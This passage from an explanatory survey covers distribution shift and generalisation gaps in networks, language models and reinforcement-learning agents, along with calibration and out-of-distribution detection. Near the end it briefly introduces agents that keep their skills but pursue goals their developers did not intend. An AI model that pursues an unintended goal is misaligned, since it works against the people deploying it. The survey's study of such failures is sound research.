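The line also connects the two gaps distinguished in the first section. When Miller and colleagues changed the regularisation, the length of training or the number of training examples, the models moved along the line. So on these shifts, reducing overfitting does improve accuracy on the new distribution, but only by as much as the line predicts from the gain in held-out accuracy. To make networks more robust than that, a method has to raise their accuracy on the new distribution above what the line predicts.

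The bound by Ben-David and colleagues can limit how far apart the two errors are, but it doesn't predict this pattern. Even when the errors are far apart, a developer can use the line to predict one from the other, once enough models have been tested on both distributions.

That last condition is hard to check in practice because doing so requires labelled examples from the new distribution. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a similar pattern in how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where both patterns hold, researchers can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy without labels, found that current methods fail when the data contain a strong spurious correlation. One likely reason is that networks relying on the same shortcut agree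 even when they are wrong.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to this pattern. On the tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals had between about 50% (chance) and 95% accuracy at the new one. On CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation when the noise was equally strong in every direction. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, as expected from the simple model.

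Higher held-out accuracy can also go with lower accuracy on a new distribution, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks for the tissue slides, using different seeds and training for 1 to 10 epochs. As training went on, accuracy at the old hospitals tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the new one fell. The pattern became much clearer when they trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. They also found inverse patterns, to some extent, on four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds.

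Earlier studies could easily miss this inverse pattern, which vanished when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for 10 epochs and pooled all ten networks in one plot. Different architectures trained in the standard way often learn similar features, so even a large collection of them may cover only part of what networks can learn. When held-out accuracy conflicts with accuracy on the new distribution, a developer who picks the model with the highest held-out accuracy will miss the best one for the new distribution.

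Noisy labels can produce the same conflict. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, fitting noise in weak directions added only 0.01 to the expected error. If the variance in those directions is 100 times as large on another distribution, the same weights add 1.0, which equals the total error of a model that always predicts zero. So overfitting that is harmless on the training distribution may cause large errors on another.

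A strong correlation between models' accuracy on old and new data can hide failures on part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy across models was 0.86. On a selected 55,000 of the 71,433 images, it was −0.60. These correlations can both hold if the models with higher held-out accuracy do much better on the remaining images. For example, a model that scores 3 points lower than another on 77% of the images and 20 points higher on the other 23% scores 2.3 points higher overall.

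A search for negative correlations could find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models to select the images and another to test the selection. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Mislabelled images might explain part of it, because a better model disagrees with wrong labels more often, but they would have to be very common to account for most of a test set. The subsets with a negative correlation also varied a lot in size. On PACS, which tests whether networks can recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation was about 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the line is "often" an artefact of pooling unlike examples, and in the published version that it "can be". The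 variation between data sets supports the published wording better.

If a shortcut reverses between two distributions, models that rely on it more should do better on the first and worse on the second. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that a benchmark probably doesn't contain this harmful kind of shift if models' accuracies on the two distributions form a clean positive line. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore little evidence of whether a model relies on shortcuts. Many real shifts may be milder, though, and for those, held-out accuracy is a good guide to which model to use.

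### Arithmetic problems with new names and numbers

It is harder to say what counts as a new distribution for language models, because their training text covers so much. One approach is to change a familiar problem in ways that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public arithmetic test, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each template and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

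The scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone would produce variation of this size, though Mirzadeh and colleagues take it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores differ by about 18 points on average. The variation does show that the models' success depended partly on the version of a problem, but this is true of anyone who makes occasional mistakes. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made a related statistical criticism in 2025.

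The average fall is harder to dismiss, because 21 of the 25 models scored towards the high end of their range on the original problems compared with the new versions. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so these results aren't independent, and those originals may happen to be easier than typical versions. But changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. That fits well with the models having memorised leaked answers, since a memorised answer would still be right if Sophie became Maria but not if 12 apples became 17. The fall was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

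Accuracy also fell when Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to the problems, and it fell faster with each one. Longer problems are harder for people too, and the researchers note that an extra clause doesn't always add one step of reasoning.

The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from adding an irrelevant clause to a math problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the scores of all the models tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time. A rule that uses every number fails on these problems, though it works well in training because school problems rarely include numbers that aren't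 needed. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same problem without the irrelevant clause didn't restore most models' accuracy, though it helped some weaker models a lot.

### Reasoning outside the training distribution

Outsiders don't know exactly what those models were trained on. In the 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on text they generated themselves. The tasks were to transform strings of letters, for example by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, or by rotating the letters within the string. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

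The models were almost perfect on combinations of transformations they had seen. Their accuracy collapsed on new combinations, lengths and formats, and they often wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. A small amount of training on the new kind of task restored their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this step-by-step reasoning reproduces patterns from the training distribution and fails outside it.

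The experiment is good evidence about the models it used, but it can't show whether large models learn to combine operations in general. A tiny network that has seen only a few operations on letters arguably had no chance to learn this. A large model has seen thousands of kinds of procedure, and its training data may contain the pattern that steps can be recombined. Testing whether large models learn that pattern requires tasks that are unfamiliar to them as well.

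ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an attempt at such a test. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. At release, the best model scored about 0.5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's models. With software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers, it scored 99.9%.

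The rise shows that current models can handle some environments they have never seen, but it doesn't show why they improved. One explanation is that the newer models are better at exploring and drawing conclusions in general. The other is that developers trained them on many similar games, in which case the test environments would be new examples from a familiar distribution, and the score would be closer to ordinary held-out accuracy. Both can be true, since practice on many different games may be how a model learns to explore. Many of the remaining failures also came from how the model kept track of its observations, as the 37-point difference between the two sets of software shows.

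Scores on this one test aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations. It would be more informative to test the same models on a kind of task that differs from all the games in their training data. If training on similar games explains the rise, the old and new models' scores should be much closer on that task.

### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If shortcuts cause much of the distribution gap, training that discourages them should reduce it. The most direct method is group-weighted training, such as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which tracks the loss on each group of training examples and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example.

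In WILDS, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group of the toxic comments data set from 56.0% to 70.0%. All the groups in that test also appear in training. On the other nine data sets, where the test involves new sources or a new period, group DRO did no better than standard training and sometimes did much worse. On the camera traps, it scored 23.9, compared with 31.0 for standard training. This fits the limits of importance weighting, since giving more weight to known groups adds no information about an unknown one.

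Developers often don't have group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a way to find the exceptions to a shortcut without these labels. A fully trained network classifies typical images by a shared rule but memorises each exception separately, so a fixed disturbance of the input changes its predictions far more often on the exceptions. Giving the detected images more influence in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The result supports the previous section's account of shortcuts.

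Very small groups remain a problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that corrected networks consistently scored higher on held-out data than on the final test, partly because the researchers had used the held-out scores to choose the networks. If a rare group has only two held-out examples, a network with a 50% chance on each gets both right a quarter of the time.

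Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is designed for data from sources that don't appear in training. It tries to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. In their example, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in another, while a digit's shape agrees with it in 75% of images in both. An ordinary network relies on colour, since it is more accurate than shape in both environments. IRM should ignore colour, because the best way to predict the label from it differs between the two. In the test environment, where colour agreed with the label in only 10% of images, an ordinary network scored about 17% and IRM about 67%.

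IRM has not repeated this success on real shifts. It scored lower than standard training on eight of the nine WILDS data sets where Koh and colleagues tried it, and less than half as high on the camera-trap images.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, made the broadest comparison of methods for reducing the fall. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven data sets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. A network is trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. Earlier papers had reported gains for many special methods, but they had used different networks, data and ways of choosing the final model. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested every method under the same conditions, with a careful search for good settings, plain training matched the best of them. They argue that a method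 is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose a model without seeing the new domain.

Later results for IRM are similar. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), IRM and plain training used the same fixed pretrained features and scored within half a point of each other on average on three DomainBed data sets. On PACS, both scored 93.2% on photographs and 37.6% on sketches. The paper reports average gains of 2 to 4 points for its own method, but these need independent confirmation because earlier gains of this kind disappeared in DomainBed's tests.

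IRM can fail even if the shortcut explanation is right, so these failures don't refute it. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that, even in a linear model, IRM may need more training environments than there are spurious features. Two hospitals provide only two environments but may differ in hundreds of ways. A large network can also fit every training example almost perfectly in every environment, which makes IRM's penalty nearly zero whatever features the network uses. Still, the failures suggest that shortcuts are only part of the explanation. A network that has seen no sketches may lack features for recognising them, and removing its reliance on colour or texture doesn't supply those features.

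### Broad pretraining

Pretraining on other data can supply what the training data lack, but it also makes methods harder to compare. For example, sketches are not a new domain for a model whose pretraining data included them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for leaving the role of pretrained weights unspecified.

The effect of pretraining on ImageNet depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained networks did better on both the old and new distributions. On satellite images and rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch fell on the same line when accuracy on the new distribution was plotted against accuracy on the old one. On the camera traps, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs show animals and objects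 from many angles, which helps with new cameras, whereas satellite images are all taken from above.

ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 had a smaller distribution gap than the usual line predicts, so part of the usual fall in accuracy comes from fitting patterns specific to CIFAR-10. These networks still did worse on the rebuilt test, which suggests that its images are also harder for networks.

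The largest gains came from CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2021 on 400 million images and captions from the internet. CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet, by comparing each image with a description of each class. Its largest version correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet. On a collection of sketches of the same classes, the standard network's accuracy fell to 25.2% and CLIP's only to 60.2%, a 35-point difference that put CLIP far above the line.

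CLIP differs from the standard network in several ways, including the amount of training data, the use of captions and the training objective. Alex Fang and colleagues tested these separately in 2022. Networks trained on ImageNet images with their original captions were hardly more robust than ordinary ones, while networks trained on a more varied set of images were more robust even without captions. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the data is the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contribute little or nothing.

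Varied training data could help by teaching a network features that carry over to styles it has never seen, or by including the test styles. In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by removing the training images most similar to the test images, until the closest remaining ones were no more similar than the closest images in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the remaining data lost accuracy on some tests, but its overall performance stayed high, which seemed to favour the first explanation.

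However, removing the closest matches to particular sketches leaves plenty of other sketches in the data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles, building one training set of natural photographs only and another of drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on comparable amounts of mixed data. A large part of CLIP's success on sketches therefore came from the sketches in its training data.

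The second study is the better test of generalisation to a new style, because the first left that style in the training data. Its findings also fit the materials results, where models did well on apparently new cases that their training data covered. Broad pretraining reduces the distribution gap largely by including more distributions in the training data. This helps users whose images resemble something on the internet, but it helps a hospital with an unusual scanner much less.

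## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the problem of confident errors

A hospital with an unusual scanner could still safely use a network that gave a warning whenever it was likely to be wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes such warnings a goal separate from accuracy. The paper describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and its seventh section covers one of them, robustness to distributional change.

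In that section, a developer trains a model on a distribution $p_0$, which has plenty of labelled examples, and uses it on a different distribution $p^*$, which has few or none (these are the $P$ and $Q$ of earlier sections). The paper requires the model to perform well on $p^*$ often and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human help. A network that misreads 20% of a new hospital's X-rays may still be useful if its confidence is low on exactly those images, because a doctor can check them. If a network misreads only 5% but reports 99% confidence on each of those images, the doctor has no reason to check them.

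"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses speech recognition as its real-world example. Systems trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy speech but are often highly confident in their wrong answers, as some of the researchers had seen themselves. The paper's other main example is an imaginary cleaning robot. Harsh materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. In both cases the robot has the right goal but misjudges the situation.

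Silent failure matters more in a system that acts. A person who reads a speech system's transcription can often notice a mistake, but a system that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone can correct it. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power. Automatic safety checks may not help, because a check that relies on a trained network, such as one that decides whether a route is clear, can also fail silently on unfamiliar inputs.

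Concrete Problems in AI Safety discusses confident errors as a problem of the distribution gap. It offers no theory of the generalisation gap, and comes closest when it notes that a finite training set leaves a model's parameters uncertain. The paper distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how common each label is, so Liu and colleagues are only partly fair in criticising it for treating distribution shift as one general concept.

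### Assumptions that connect the two distributions

The first group of proposals assumes covariate shift, where $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Developers can then use importance weighting or a well-specified family of models, meaning one that contains the true relation between input and label. If the family is well-specified, the same model is best on both distributions.

Amodei and colleagues object that the weights vary enormously unless the two distributions are close, and that real model families are often misspecified. Very flexible families help only up to a point, because even if the family contains every possible computer program, finite data can only single out programs up to a certain length. Their most serious objection is that nobody can test the covariate-shift assumption without labels from $p^*$, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

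"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers assuming label shift instead. This assumption is easier to test because it implies that the new inputs are a mixture of the old classes in different proportions. If no such mixture fits the new inputs, the assumption is false. But the method requires a model of how each class generates its inputs, and it can perform very badly when that model is wrong.

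Ten years later, the untestable assumption that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same is still standard. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels. Reweighting has changed more, because exact weights are often impossible to calculate for complex data such as images. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues review instead give extra weight to training examples that a simpler model got wrong. This can help with rare groups in the training data, but the weighted loss no longer estimates the error on $p^*$.

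A second group of proposals uses partially specified models, which make assumptions about only some aspects of the data. Suppose a label equals $w^* \cdot x$ plus noise, and we assume only that the noise averages zero for every input. The noise may have any shape and be larger for some inputs than for others. The data still determine $w^*$, and these weights give the lowest squared error even if the distribution of inputs changes.

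Economists had developed many methods that make only partial assumptions, but machine learning researchers had hardly used them. Amodei and colleagues asked whether these methods could work beyond simple problems or would give only very cautious predictions. Invariant risk minimisation also makes only a partial assumption, and its poor results on real distribution shifts suggest that the doubt was justified, at least for that method.

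### Estimating error without labels

Another proposal is to estimate a model's error rate on $p^*$ from unlabelled inputs. This could work even when the new inputs are too unfamiliar for accurate prediction, because the method only has to detect that the error is large.

It requires an assumption about the errors, such as independence. Suppose three classifiers choose between two classes, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent and equally common in both classes. If classifier $i$ has accuracy $p_i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree, then

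$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad (2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.64, and the first classifier's accuracy is 90%, calculated without any labels. But if all three classifiers identify birds from the same background, they always agree, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% even when every answer is wrong.

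*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) develops a much more general method from assumptions of this kind. The method doesn't require the new distribution to be close to the old one, but the task is impossible without some assumption, because the unseen labels could be anything. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier requires assumptions strong enough to determine the new $p(y \mid x)$ uniquely from the labelled training distribution and the new inputs. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

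Researchers continue to improve these estimates for particular shifts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that existing methods rely on the outputs of the model they are evaluating, whose biases grow under shift. It uses a large outside model as an additional check and reports substantial improvements across many data sets. This check helps only where the two models don't make the same mistakes.

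### Varied training, caution and weaker contracts

Amodei and colleagues also suggest training on several distributions, which had already helped one of them with speech recognition. They add that developers would still need to test the model on very different distributions and detect situations that the training data didn't cover. Training on several distributions has had the clearest success of all the proposals, though broad pretraining works largely by covering more distributions in advance.

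Once a model detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation, it could ask a person for help. But it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complex, and in an emergency there may be no time. The model could also switch to a cautious strategy known to be safe. Methods for this existed in 2016, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reported no known work that combined them with detecting out-of-distribution failures. An agent might also gather information, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room.

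Asking for help and acting cautiously both depend on a reliable signal that something is wrong. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether confidence provides one. They trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. A system that asked for help only below 90% confidence would have been wrong in more than a third of the cases it handled alone. (The exact share depends on how many unfamiliar sequences are in the mix, since every answer on those is wrong.)

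The last proposal borrows the idea of a contract from software engineering, where a contract specifies how a component will behave if its inputs meet stated conditions. Most machine-learning systems have an implicit contract that they work if the training and test distributions are identical. Amodei and colleagues call this condition hard to check and rare in practice, and want weaker conditions that are easier to reason about.

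Theorists now have several kinds of guarantees for learning under distribution shift. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm examines the unlabelled test inputs and gives a guarantee only if they pass its checks. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) offers sharper guarantees of this type, but reports that different works give incomparable guarantees for the same setting. The standard bounds also contain the joint error $\lambda$, which in general nobody can estimate without labels from the test distribution.

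### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training examples but does not reward low confidence elsewhere. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence almost always becomes extreme far from those examples.

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. As long as no neuron switches, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, with one such function per class in each region. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outward along a ray, and it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the difference between two class scores grows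 linearly with $\alpha$.

With two classes, this difference $d$ is the log-odds, and the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If $d$ is 0.5 at some point on the ray, the confidence there is 62%. At ten times the distance, ignoring the constant, $d$ is 5 and the confidence is 99%, even though there is no new evidence for the answer. The theorem holds for almost every direction and any number of classes, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in the outer region.

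Correcting the confidence afterwards doesn't solve this. Temperature scaling, the method of Guo and colleagues, divides all the scores by a fixed number. If that number is 2, the confidence is 92% at ten times the distance but reaches 99% at twenty times. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions doesn't catch these inputs either.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't move outward forever. Networks can still be confident about images unlike any they trained on. Most of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested on handwritten digits gave high-confidence answers on Not-MNIST, which contains no digits from the training distribution.

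Other designs behave better far from the data. A radial basis function network scores an input by its distance from stored points, so all its scores approach zero far from those points and the classes become equally probable. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give equal probabilities on noise images. This lowered the networks' confidence on noise and unrelated photographs, with similar test error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, in a ReLU network, it eventually dominates the original classes far from the data. None of these results guarantees low confidence on a photograph of a waterbird on land, which may be close to the training images and still be misclassified.

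### Calibration under shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Ovadia and colleagues measured calibration error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They compared ordinary networks to networks with temperature scaling, networks that average many random predictions made with dropout left on, and ensembles that average ten separately trained networks. The table gives this error in percentage points. A quarter of the distorted test sets had an error at or above the upper quartile.

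| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method, and good calibration on ordinary held-out images didn't usually carry over to distorted ones. For example, temperature scaling can correct a network so that it is 90% confident on held-out data and right 90% of the time, but the method doesn't adjust if accuracy falls to 70% on distorted images while confidence stays at 90%. On a data set of advertising clicks, temperature scaling gave slightly worse probabilities than no correction.

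Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making one network larger didn't help. Ensembles probably did better because separately trained networks make similar predictions on familiar images but differ more on distorted ones, which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction. Averaging can't reveal mistakes that all the networks share.

### Do language models know when they are wrong?

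A language model can state how confident it is. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in people. This pattern can arise because stated confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little when the questions get harder. If so, a shift towards harder questions will make a model more overconfident.

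One of the tests asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. The reasoning models stated an average probability of 53.5%, close to the true average of 54.2%, while ordinary chat models stated 66.5% when the true average was 52.8%. So models can be well calibrated, at least on a task where they can calculate the probabilities from well-known statistics.

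Other results from 2026 are less encouraging:

- *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence was largely independent of whether an answer was right. Models also trusted an answer more when it appeared as their own. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when the user had given the answer and up to 60% when the model had.
- *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either said nothing about whether the answer was right or pointed the wrong way. This was a single narrow task.

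The first result suggests that models sometimes have the information to reject an answer but don't use it when the answer is their own. Training may contribute to this failure. The second paper cites Xie and colleagues, who found that training on example text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training for reward produces overconfidence.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model on much harder problems. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were unclear, flawed or already solved. The model's average probability for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled 9 of them, or 10.3%.

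Its ranking of the problems was more useful. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, though with only nine successes that could easily be off by 20 points. Part of the overconfidence may also come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates are noisy, a list of problems with high estimates will include many that it overrated.

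This partly meets Amodei and colleagues' second requirement. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide which conjecture to try first, but a system that acted whenever its stated confidence exceeded 60% would usually fail.

### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs can catch

Developers can add a detector that flags out-of-distribution inputs instead of relying on a model's confidence in its answer. Most detectors reuse the network. Some flag an input if the network is unsure which class it belongs to. Others flag it if its features, the network's internal description of the input, are far from those of the training examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither test measures whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data.

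A network may rightly have low confidence in its label for a familiar kind of photograph that shows two objects, and high confidence in its label for an unfamiliar one that shares the features separating the known classes. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because its training did not require features for recognising aeroplanes. In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. A detector for unfamiliar images based on the network's features had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because those features were similar for dogs and cats.

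Larger tests gave similar results. Across 14 image networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on uncertainty missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. More data and larger models improve detection, but slowly. Ensembles don't fully solve the problem either, because the networks that fit the training set agree more as it grows, even though some inputs will still be unfamiliar.

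A seemingly more direct solution is to model the input distribution and flag inputs that are improbable under $p_0$, but an input's probability under $p_0$ doesn't determine whether it is more probable under another distribution. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUC of about 0.86, while a false model centred far below zero flags only high values and has an AUC of about 0.92. The false model does better because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie mostly above zero, which we can't learn from the familiar data.

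Detecting a shift can also conflict with performing well despite it. A network that works well with a new scanner has learned to ignore the differences between scanners, so its outputs show little sign of the change. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images improved detection on most tests, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide whether they want the network to detect shifts or to stay accurate under them.

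### A familiar input with a new label

Suppose doctors lower the blood pressure that counts as high from 140 to 130. A network trained on the old labels still classifies a reading of 135 as normal, with 99% confidence, and is now wrong. The patients haven't changed, and readings of 135 are as common as before. An out-of-distribution detector's score depends on the input, the network and the training data. None of these has changed, so the score is the same, and the detector can't respond to the new definition at any threshold.

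*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in a test of monitoring methods. When only the relation between input and label changed, every measure that didn't use labels stayed exactly the same throughout the test, in both areas of application. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that unlabelled data can reveal a changed relation only if the inputs change too.

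A partial exception occurs when two groups of inputs with different labels slowly change places, so that the inputs look the same at the end as at the beginning but the labels have swapped. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that a system observing the intermediate stages may be able to follow such a change without labels, but a new medical guideline has no intermediate stages to observe.

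The hospital can measure the change directly by labelling new cases, and a moderate number may be enough. If the network's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, a random sample of 100 newly labelled cases will contain about 15 errors instead of 5, give or take 3 or 4. However, this check detects the drop in accuracy only after the network has made the mistakes.

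## Agents and fine-tuned language models that learn an unintended goal or trait

A classifier fails in a new setting by giving wrong labels, but an agent, a system that takes a series of actions, can fail in two ways. It may lose its skill and get stuck or act at random, or it may keep its skill and use it for something its developers didn't intend. Language models can fail in both ways after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task.

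### Agents that overfit to their training levels

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to more reward. Researchers used to train and test agents on the same game levels, which measures only training error. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used separate training and test levels from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The character starts on the left and earns a reward only by getting past obstacles to a coin at the far right.

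They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a three-layer network and with a deeper one.

| Training levels | Three-layer: training | Three-layer: new levels | Deeper: training | Deeper: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
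| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Every agent trained for 256 million steps. A level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an agent with 100 levels played each one more than 2,500 times on average. The gap was still 33 points, because replaying a level adds little information about other levels. The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In a maze game, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

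Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation all reduced overfitting in CoinRun. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them, perhaps because an agent can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves if some of its moves are random.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 Procgen games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In many games, agents with more training levels eventually did better even on the training levels, whereas a larger training set is usually harder for a classifier to fit. The researchers suggest that the mix of levels works as a curriculum, so that skills learned on some levels help on others.

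They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as older benchmarks do. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. These failures are ordinary generalisation gaps, and training on more levels from the same generator reduces them.

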